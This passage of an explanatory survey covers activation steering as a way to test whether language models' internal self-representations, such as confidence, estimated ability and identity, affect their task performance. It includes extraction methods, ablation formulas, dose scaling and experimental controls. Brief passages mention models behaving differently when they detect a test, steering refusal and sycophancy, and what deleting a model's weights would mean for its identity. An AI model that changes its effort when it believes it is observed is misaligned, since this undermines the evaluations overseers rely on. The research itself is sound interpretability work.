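# Activation steering as a test of whether a language model's self-representations affect its performance

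## Self-representations in language models and the question of whether they are used

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. While processing a prompt, a model computes long lists of numbers, some of which carry information about the model itself, such as how likely its answer is to be right or whether it wrote the text it is reading. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. To test whether this information affects the model's performance, researchers can strengthen or weaken the signal that carries it, keep the question the same, and count how many answers are correct.

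### Tokens, layers and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the vector after layer ℓ as a sum:

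h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and each bracketed term is one layer's contribution. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since every layer reads from the same running total, anything a researcher adds to it at a middle layer reaches all later layers.

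An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and models seem to store at least some concepts as directions in that space. The standard illustration comes from older programs that gave each word a single fixed vector. In these programs, the step from "man" to "woman" worked as a direction for gender. Adding that step to the vector for "king" gave a result closest to "queen", as Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

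It is unclear how far this example generalises. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. They distinguish the claim that networks represent all their features as directions from the weaker claim that they represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong claim. Several models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but a direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence of a direction for confidence in another, so researchers have to establish each direction separately for each model and layer.

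### Kinds of self-representation

A self-representation is an internal signal that carries information about the model itself. This definition is functional and implies nothing about consciousness. A fuel gauge carries information about its car in much the same sense. The definition does not require the model to use the information, and several quite different signals meet it.

Estimated ability concerns a whole type of task, as in "I am good at maths". Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for it in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* by placing one of two sentences before the same problem: "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" or "You are a small model that often makes mistakes". The difference between the resulting activations reflects the prompt's description of the model. It may or may not match a signal that tracks how often the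 model actually succeeds.

Confidence concerns a single answer, so a model can be strong in a subject and still have low confidence on a particular question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) define confidence as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. They gave models questions with four options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose, adjusted to match actual accuracy. In a separate pass, they asked the model to rate its certainty in words.

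A long derivation also calls for a running check on whether the answer is on course. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes a set-up in which models print two percentages after every step, one for the correctness of that step and one for the correctness of everything so far. The two can differ because a step may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Small doubts also add up. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The printed percentages are outputs, so they are at best indirect evidence of an internal signal.

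Identity concerns what "I" refers to when a model produces the word. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, consider five possibilities: the weights (the file of numbers the model learned in training), the process now running, the family of related models, the goal, and the preferences. Which one applies affects what an event means for the model. For example, deleting the weights ends a model whose identity is its weights, but is no loss to one whose identity is its goal if another system still pursues that goal. Because Hao and Ho installed these identities by further training, their work shows that identity can shape a model's choices but does not locate a direction for identity in the model's activations.

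Authorship is a narrower question, about whether the model wrote a given text. In one experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct classified summaries as its own or a person's with about 90% accuracy. This ability need not involve much of a self, since a measure of how predictable a text is to the model might be enough to produce it.

"I am being tested" is a borderline case of self-representation. Li and colleagues evoke it by contrasting a prompt that announces scoring with one in which a friend asks casually, and they class it as awareness of the environment rather than of the self. That seems right, since the fact concerns the situation and would hold for any model given the same prompt. It still matters for experiments on self-representation, because a model that works harder when tested would show much the same change in score as one whose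 estimate of its own ability had shifted.

### Encoded versus used

Researchers usually look for such signals with a linear probe. They collect activations from many labelled examples, some produced under the "expert" sentence and some under the "small model" one, and train a classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it then sorts new examples correctly, the activations encode the property.

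A probe's accuracy depends greatly on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues discuss work on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. So a failed probe may only mean that the researcher described the property in the wrong way.

A more serious limit is that a probe can recover information that the model does not represent or use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes, Elazar and colleagues (2021) made the same point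 with data. They removed properties from a model's activations, observed how it behaved, and concluded that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the task.

The worry is especially pressing for self-representations. When a prompt contains the words "mathematical expert", later activations will almost inevitably carry some trace of them, so we learn very little when a probe detects it. Li and colleagues also describe information that a model encodes but apparently doesn't use. Their probes distinguished almost perfectly between prompts that called for an explanation to a researcher and those that called for one to a five-year-old, yet pushing activations along that direction barely changed the answers.

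An intervention would settle whether a model uses its self-representations. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y with everything else held fixed. Rewording the prompt does not meet this standard well, because new words change many things at once. Researchers therefore change the activation itself, either by adding a multiple of the direction (steering) or by removing the activation's component along it (ablation).

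### Three conditions for a causal claim

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into three conditions, which she adapts for language models from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property.

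Her example is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Suppose someone claims the model made this error because it took "waltzes" for a verb. A probe for parts of speech would show that the model's activations encode this kind of information. If the model uses the information, removing it should make the model worse at judging grammar. If the explanation is right for this sentence, changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

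The same tests apply to a model's estimate of its own ability, with some complications. A model might solve nine in ten linear equations and two in ten olympiad geometry problems.

To show that the information is present, researchers would train a probe to predict these success rates from the activation just before the answer begins. The probe would have to work on types of problem that were not in its training data. Otherwise it may only have learned to recognise types of problem, such as geometry.

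If a model uses an estimate of its own mathematical ability, removing that estimate while leaving the ability intact should lower its score. The effect will depend on the task, since a model that must answer immediately with a single token has little opportunity to act on the estimate, while one that can reason at length or decline to answer has more. The estimate must also be fairly accurate, because a model that badly underrates itself might do better without it.

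Altering the model's estimate of its own ability gives the most informative test, and the predicted effect depends on whether that estimate was too low or too high. If the model solves 80% of algebra problems but its internal signal corresponds to 40%, moving the signal towards 80% should improve performance and moving it towards zero should harm it. The prediction reverses for a model that overrates itself, since a lower estimate might prompt it to check its work. There is therefore no general reason to expect greater confidence to improve results. Many steering experiments, including those of Li and colleagues, push the signal by the same amount on every question, which alters the estimate without correcting it.

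Philosophers do not agree on all three conditions, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the list, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a single task, which makes claims about it less general. Both objections concern what should count as a representation, whereas a question about performance already involves dependence on the task. The alteration test is also worth keeping for a practical reason. Almost any damage to a network lowers its score, but few changes lower the score when applied in one direction and raise it when applied in the other.

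All of this assumes that the intervention changes only one property, which is hard to guarantee because the same activation carries information about many. Harding describes a case in which a researcher removes information about singular and plural, unknowingly disrupts the model's parse of the sentence as well, and so misinterprets the resulting errors. A direction for ability might likewise also encode a formal tone or a tendency to write long answers. Harding suggests probing for other properties before and after the intervention, and comparing the changes with those from a random intervention of similar size.

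An ablation can also leave a model's score unchanged even though the model uses the information. Later layers may contain back-up mechanisms that cancel the effect of the change, and the network may also represent the concept in more than one place. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that makes a model refuse requests does not show that refusal is represented only there. An unchanged score after an ablation is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

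### Why a self-representation might affect performance, and why it might not

One plausible way for a model's estimate of its own ability to affect its performance is by changing how much reasoning it writes before answering. Every token passes through the same stack of layers, so a model cannot spend extra computation on a hard token, but it can add computation by writing more tokens. A low estimate might lead a model to take smaller steps or check its arithmetic, while a high one might lead it to answer straight away.

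Confidence could also control when a model stops reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a chemistry problem that the model Qwen 3 32B had already answered correctly. When the researchers lowered a confidence signal and let the model continue, it began to consider other possibilities. Reconsidering an answer helps only when the answer is wrong, so the value of such a signal depends on its accuracy.

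Kumaran and colleagues treat the decision to decline a question or ask for help as a two-stage process, in which the model forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns nothing, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, that threshold is 75%. Under such a rule, a model that acted on an accurate estimate of that chance would score a good deal higher without getting any more questions right.

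All of these routes affect how much of its existing mathematical skill a model uses, without teaching it any new mathematics. Steering should therefore help most where a model gives up early or fails to check its work, and hardly at all where it lacks the knowledge.

Steering a model towards "I often make mistakes" might also lower its score by making it imitate someone who makes mistakes. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, and text attributed to a poor mathematician tends to contain mistakes. The effect on performance would be real, but it would be little evidence about whether the model uses an estimate of its own ability when it plans its work.

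It is also quite possible that a self-representation has no effect on the task, perhaps because the signal arises too late. Kumaran and colleagues allow that confidence may be a direct consequence of generating an answer. If the answer is already settled when the signal appears, changing the signal will not change the answer, though it could still affect whether the model offers it.

Alternatively, the signal may affect only how the model talks about itself. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a confidence direction raised and lowered the confidence percentages that models stated. The models had no problems to solve, so the experiment could not show whether the direction also affects problem solving. Konrad argues in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* that what a model reports about itself is evidence of how it behaves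 under a particular prompt, but does not on its own establish that the model contains a model of itself. To learn whether confidence affects problem solving, researchers have to steer the model while it solves problems and then mark its answers.

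## How a direction is found, added and removed

To find a direction for steering a model, researchers usually run it on two sets of texts that differ in the property they care about and compare the activations. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, using a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition. Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a broader programme. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes it as an approach to a model's high-level properties through patterns that span many of its internal units.

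### From contrasting prompts to a steered answer

In a typical example, Li and colleagues looked for a direction for estimated ability by writing 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same maths question and differed only in one sentence, which said "expert" in one prompt and "often makes mistakes" in the other. If the "expert" prompts had contained harder questions, the direction would also have reflected question difficulty.

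They ran the model on all 400 prompts and saved the activation of the last prompt token at every layer. They computed one vector per layer from these activations. They then gave the model new maths questions and added the vector to the activations at one layer, or subtracted it from them, while the model generated answers. Its weights didn't change, so any difference from the unsteered answers comes from the vector.

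Other methods differ in the first step. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes one for personality traits that uses five pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 20 questions. Running every question under all ten prompts gives 200 samples.

Choosing the layer and strength takes care, because a researcher who tries enough settings will find one that looks good by luck. Raj splits the examples into three parts and computes the vectors from the first. He uses the second to choose the layer and strength, trying strengths of +1 and −1 at every layer, then nine strengths at each of nine layers around the best one. He fixes both choices before he measures the reported result on the third part.

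### Difference in means, probe weights and SAE latents

The simplest direction is the difference in means:

v = (average of h over the positive examples) − (average of h over the negative examples)

Averaging cancels whatever varies from question to question but keeps every consistent difference between the two sets, including any the researcher didn't want. Li and colleagues computed such differences for six properties, including estimated ability, perceived risk and effort, and found that one direction accounted for 68 to 97% of the variation in them. They interpret this direction as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt. That interpretation is uncertain because both prompts in each pair carry an added sentence, but the result suggests that a raw difference for "ability" may contain a lot besides ability.

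For this reason they steered with the weights of a linear probe instead of the difference in means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe learns the direction that best separates the individual examples, which may differ from the direction between the two averages. Suppose two numbers in the activation are both higher by 1 on average in the "expert" set, but one varies much more between examples than the other. The difference in means gives them equal weight, while the probe relies mostly on the steadier one. This makes the probe better at detecting the property, but its direction may still be wrong for steering if later layers use the noisier number.

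The two methods often produce similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

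A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a ready-made list of directions. It is a separate network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few active features, or latents, out of a very large set. As *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) describes, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Each latent has its own vector in the decoder, which researchers can add to steer the model. To pick latents, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) computes the difference in each one's average activity between texts that show a behaviour and neutral texts. A direction that combines only a few selective latents should include less unrelated information than a difference in means.

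A latent that is active alongside a behaviour may do little to produce it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected latents by the size of an association coefficient and then steered with them. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases across the tests.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) has an example closer to self-representation. Without steering, a cluster of introspective words appeared in 75% of a model's answers to introspective prompts and 2.8% of its answers to control prompts. Adding three related latents at a strength of 500 raised both figures to 88.9%. The latents could evidently insert introspective vocabulary whether or not the prompt was introspective, but that is not the same as making the model introspect. At a strength of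 1,000, every output was degenerate.

The choice of method can matter a lot, even for a simple property such as the language of the answer. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept the component that best separated two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering with this component switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for contrastive activation addition with changes of similar size.

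To predict whether a direction will work, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance within the two sets. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. In a simulation where they knew the true direction, a higher ratio also went with a more accurate estimate of it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, found no meaningful relationship between the distance between the averages and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The results could disagree because it did not account for the variance within the sets, or because it scored written responses instead of preferences between fixed options. A large distance between the averages does not guarantee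 that the direction is accurate.

### Which text, and which token

All three methods start from saved activations, so their results also depend on which activations the researcher saves. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning a given object, using many emoji, refusing and talking nonsense. They took activations from a prompt that asks for the behaviour, from a prompt plus an answer that shows it, or from the answer alone. In each case they used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens, and they kept the rest of the procedure the same.

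| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These are average success rates, each at the best layer and strength for that source. The most successful source contains no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations recorded when the model is about to do something give a good steering signal, while those recorded afterwards mostly reflect what the text already contains.

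They checked this on simple completion tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that already included the answer, "small". In the main tasks, vectors from a prompt and answer together steered fairly well. But when the researchers removed the component these vectors shared with the "just before" direction, the success rate fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

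This result supports Li and colleagues' choice to read the last prompt token, but it also suggests caution about what they found there. When the model is about to follow the instruction "you are an expert", its state may contain a plan to sound like an expert as well as any estimate of ability. A confidence direction taken from finished sentences such as "I am certain" may capture the style of confident writing and have little to do with how the model solves the next problem.

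The comparison text also affects how well a direction works. Ye and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the activation for the same question and the same opening of the answer, without the instruction. For Gemma-2-9B with simple averages, success was 0.288 with no subtraction, 0.601 with ordinary negative examples and 0.863 with this matched text. The equivalent for estimated ability would be to subtract the activation for a prompt that doesn't describe the model. Subtracting the activation for the "often makes mistakes" prompt instead gives a direction that mixes the presence of expertise with the absence of error.

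The genre of the source text can change the direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used descriptions, dialogues and narration to extract directions for the same traits from the model Apertus-8B, and the cosine similarities between genres were below 0.5. Directions from dialogue had an average effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts and 5.3 on narrative ones, though results varied widely between prompts.

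The best token to read from is not always the last one. Chat models wrap each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best position to read from. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) searched the tokens after the user's instruction in three models. The best one was the last in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen 3 8B.

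### Adding, subtracting and removing

Given a direction v, steering replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. Removal, or ablation, takes away only as much of v as the activation contains. If v has length 1, the amount is the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Removal is then

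h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) represents estimated ability, and the activation on a hard problem is h = (4, 2). The component of h along v is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Removing the direction means subtracting 4v = (2.4, 3.2), which leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose component along v is zero. Subtracting a larger multiple, 6v = (3.6, 4.8), leaves (0.4, −2.8), whose component along v is negative (−2).

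Now add an easy problem with the activation (7.6, 6.8), whose component along v is 10.

| | Hard problem | Component | Easy problem | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (4, 2) | 4 | (7.6, 6.8) | 10 |
| Subtract 6v | (0.4, −2.8) | −2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Remove v | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Set to the average, 7 | (5.8, 4.4) | 7 | (5.8, 4.4) | 7 |

Subtraction lowers both estimates by 6 but preserves the gap between them, so the model can still use this signal to tell which problem is easier. Removal erases the gap. If a model uses the signal only to compare the two problems, subtraction could leave its performance unchanged while removal could greatly reduce it. Both interventions would affect a model that stops working on a problem whenever its estimate falls below some threshold.

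The last row of the table is the version of removal that restores the average. Zero sounds neutral, but if the component normally lies between 4 and 10, zero is an extremely low estimate, and a fall in the score could be a reaction to that. Srivastav therefore uses

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·v)v

where μ is the average activation. This sets the component to its usual value for every input. It takes away the information about the particular problem without also telling the model that it is hopeless.

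In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it as evidence on whether it is necessary. The evidence from removal is usually harder to interpret. When Srivastav removed a language direction from the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters in its Chinese answers fell from 0.890 to 0.176. He reads this as the model falling back on English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary for choosing a language. A model without its usual estimate of its own ability might likewise fall back on a default level of effort.

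Later layers can also write the component back into the residual stream after it is removed at one layer. Wang and colleagues remove it at every layer from one third to two thirds of the way through the model. When a property occupies several directions, they use the formula h′ = (I − P)h, where P picks out the part of h that lies in the space those directions span. Removing overlapping directions one by one with the simple formula would not generally clear that space, because removing one can reintroduce part of another.

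Subtraction can also change more than the researcher intends. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tried to change the tense and aspect of a model's sentences by adding the new form and subtracting the old one. The subtraction lowered performance by an average of 4% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.5% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing only the component of the old form that was present mostly avoided the problem.

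### How strong a push is

A steering strength means very little until we know how long the activation is. The length of a vector, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 100 changes it by 1%, and adding it to an activation of length 5 changes it by 20%. The useful figure is therefore

relative dose = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used steering strengths of 40 to 60, which were 9 to 14% of the activations' average length of about 430. The activations were this large partly because the model stored its weights in a compressed format. In an uncompressed model of the same design, a strength of about 7 would have had the same effect.

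Using the same steering dose in different models can give misleading results. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) applied a dose that steered Qwen3-8B-Base to Gemma-3-4B, where the typical difference between topics was 666.6 units long, compared with 18.1 in Qwen. The dose changed 13 of 1,624 answers, and a random direction changed 12. A dose scaled to Gemma changed 118. Someone who saw only the unscaled result might well have concluded that Gemma resists steering. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a similar problem within one family of models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* Their raw difference vectors ranged from 12 to 27% of the activation's length depending on the model, so the same α was more than twice as strong in one model as in another.

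Researchers disagree on how to scale the push. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales it to the length of each token's own activation, so α = 0.1 always means a push 10% as long as that activation. Many others use the average activation length for the layer, which is reasonable if lengths are similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) supports this assumption for last-token activations, whose lengths had a standard deviation of at most 14.6% of the mean in the later layers of eight models. The average should still come from the relevant tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the direction comes from the last token, but the scale is an average over every position, including the meaningless padding that makes prompts equally long.

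*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) instead measures the push against the difference in means, so that α = 1 equals one typical step from a neutral scene to a threatening one. In that model the activations were 244 to 391 units long and the steps were 33 to 59. Scaling to the full length of the activation would have made a push of α = 1 about seven times as large as any contrast in the data. The difference in means seems the more informative unit for self-representations, because it relates the push to a difference found in the model between, say, "expert" and "error-prone" prompts. The percentage of activation length is still useful for comparing models.

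The pushes Li and colleagues used may have been small by either measure. They added a vector of length 1 with α set to +1 or −1, which would be 2% of the length of an activation of length 50 and 0.2% of one of length 500. If such a push has no effect, an obvious possible reason is that it was too small.

Adding a large vector also weakens the rest of the activation. A vector at right angles to h makes the activation only 0.5% longer if it is a tenth of h's length, but one as long as h makes the activation 41% longer and turns it by 45 degrees. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds the same pattern in real models, with little growth at low and moderate strengths and more at high ones. Each part of a transformer rescales the activation to a standard size before processing it. When the added vector is as long as h, this rescaling reduces everything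 else in the activation, including information about the problem the model is meant to solve, to 71% of its former strength.

### Where to apply it

The best layer to steer differs between models and tasks. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese most reliably in layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range. Wu and colleagues steered concepts such as Paris in a series of Qwen3 models and always found the best layer at about 80% of the depth. Strong steering in late layers can also cause repetitive or otherwise broken text. Across 20 combinations of model and language direction, Srivastav found that this began at a median of 75% of the depth.

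A layer where a probe works well may not be a good place to steer. Li and colleagues steered at whichever layer had the most accurate probe. In Qwen3-14B, that was around layers 4 to 6 of 40 for most properties. A probe that early may be detecting the wording of the prompt before the model has done much with it. Steering in the last few layers can change the next word, but it leaves the model little computation in which to use a changed estimate of its ability. Steering at either end would not be a fair test of whether the model uses that estimate.

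The researcher must also decide which tokens to change. *Rule vs. Consequence* alters only the final token of the prompt, Taimeskhanov and colleagues alter every prompt token, and Ye and colleagues alter the tokens the model generates. Srivastav compares steering the last prompt token, the generated tokens and both. Steering one prompt token can still influence the whole answer, since later tokens draw on it through attention. But in a long solution, they also draw on everything the model has written since, whereas steering every generated token applies the change again at each step. Steering one prompt token would therefore test whether an initial estimate of ability affects how the model starts a solution, while steering every generated token would test whether a sustained estimate affects how it continues.

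### What steering does inside the model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in prior belief. "Belief" here is the probability that the model's behaviour gives to a concept, such as a certain personality. In Bayesian reasoning, a prior belief combines with evidence to give an updated one, and if we write beliefs as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the two simply add. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence and that steering shifts the prior:

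log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−δ) + aα

Here b is the starting belief, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a is how sensitive the model is to steering. The constants γ and δ describe how quickly the effect of the examples grows, with each new example adding a little less than the one before.

The formula predicts an S-shaped response to steering. If a = 1 and a model shows some behaviour 10% of the time without steering, strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raise that rate to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86%. Steering has much less effect when the model already shows the behaviour almost always or almost never. At 99%, for example, a strength of 1 adds about half a percentage point.

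To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions and answers that displayed a given personality. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.98 across five personalities. However, the account held only for strengths between −3 and 3, or −1.5 and 1.5 for some personalities, and steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct.

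Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar S-shape differently, from a simplified model of next-word prediction, and observe a mostly S-shaped trend in real models. They explain that as the strength α grows, most words related to the concept become more likely, peak and then decline, because probability shifts to a handful of words most closely tied to the direction. Eventually the added direction dominates the activation and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Models that they steered very strongly towards mathematics gave high probability to words like "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" whatever the preceding text. This probably explains why Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with strength and then falls.

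The formula describes only how often a model behaves in keeping with a concept, for example by agreeing that it is an expert, so it does not predict an S-shaped curve for accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of a model steering works through. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens into the current one. The researchers steered three models towards or away from refusing requests while forcing one of these two operations to run as it would have without steering. Fixing the attention weights weakened the steering effect by an average of 8.83%, and fixing the copied information weakened it by 64%. Keeping the steering vector out of the inputs to the MLPs weakened it by 45%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but they show that steering works mainly by changing the information that heads copy, with a substantial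 contribution from the MLPs.

An attention head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix, so the steering vector adds the same thing to the head's output on every prompt, apart from changes in scale. This fits fairly well with the idea that steering shifts a prior belief. Cheng and colleagues also found that vectors from different extraction methods acted through largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two "confidence" directions with low cosine similarity might therefore have much the same effect.

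Refusal is only one behaviour, though, and the largest of the three models had 8 billion parameters. A model that responds to low confidence by checking an earlier line would presumably have to change which tokens its attention heads attend to. Steering a self-representation could therefore depend much more on changes in attention patterns than steering refusal does.

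## How an effect on performance is measured and what can imitate one

To test whether a self-representation affects performance, most researchers measure accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse. In a multiple-choice test, steering could raise the probability of the right option from 55% to 90% on every question without changing any answers. Some researchers therefore also record the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The margin can show smaller effects, though a change in it may make no difference to anyone who uses the model.

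Answer length, usually counted in tokens, can help explain a change in accuracy, but length alone is weak evidence of effort. A model that writes more after being steered towards a low estimate of its own ability might be checking its work, or it might be rambling.

When a model may decline a question or pass it on, the outcome measured is delegation, and accuracy on the remaining questions can be misleading. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and after steering it declines 20, including 15 it would have got wrong. It now answers 75 of 80 correctly, or 94%, although it solves fewer problems than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, the total rises from 60 to 70. Without the penalty, it falls from 80 to 75. Researchers need to report how many questions the model answered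 and how many of those it got right.

Another language model often judges open-ended answers. Raj hid the steering condition from the judge, which reduces one source of bias, but did not check its scores against human ratings. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had a judge score each answer separately for the target trait, coherence and relevance, which is useful because an answer can display a trait vividly while ignoring the question. However, they treated refusals as missing, which in a test of ability would inflate the score of a model that refuses the hard questions. Judges matter even more in the later experiments on models that restart a steered answer, because they have to compare two attempts.

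### The comparisons a test needs

Testing whether a direction for estimated ability affects maths performance requires the model to answer the same questions with the direction added, with it subtracted and with no steering, at several strengths. Raj's judged answers show why both signs are needed. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the average score was 1.35 out of 4 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, it was 1.86 with no steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A test with only positive steering would have appeared to succeed in both cases, but because hallucination rose with either sign, its increase looks more like a general disturbance.

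Steering a self-representation in both directions is not enough to rule out damage as the cause of a drop in performance. If a model's estimate of its ability is already accurate, moving it either way could make the model worse, just as damage would. A norm-matched random control helps by repeating the experiment with a random direction of the same length. If accuracy falls just as far, the self-estimate isn't needed to explain the drop. One random direction may be unrepresentative, so Raj drew 20 for each of 109 steering settings. The real vectors raised the probability of the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones left it almost unchanged.

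A random direction is a rather lenient control, because later layers may make little use of it. Raj added two stricter ones. He made the first by swapping the positive and negative examples in about half the pairs before averaging, which keeps the texts and the procedure but destroys the contrast. He made the second by scaling random directions until they disturbed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. Neither control had much effect on the target behaviour.

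A direction for something unrelated can be a harder test than a random direction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. They measured the change in margin on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in activations from a correctly prompted run at all remaining layers. The past-tense vector scored 0.544, a random direction of the same length scored 0.175, and a vector for a different task, also at the same length, scored 0.665. The random control alone would have wrongly suggested that the past-tense direction in particular mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the task was translation into Spanish, the right vector scored 0.824 and the vector for a different task scored −0.028. For estimated ability, a direction for formality or answer length would be a sensible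 comparison.

The last comparison is with a task on which the self-representation should not matter, such as naming a capital city in one token. If a "high ability" vector improves these answers as much as it improves long derivations, it probably does not work through the self-representation. The unsteered model must get some of the capitals wrong, or there is nothing for the vector to improve.

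### Damage from strong steering

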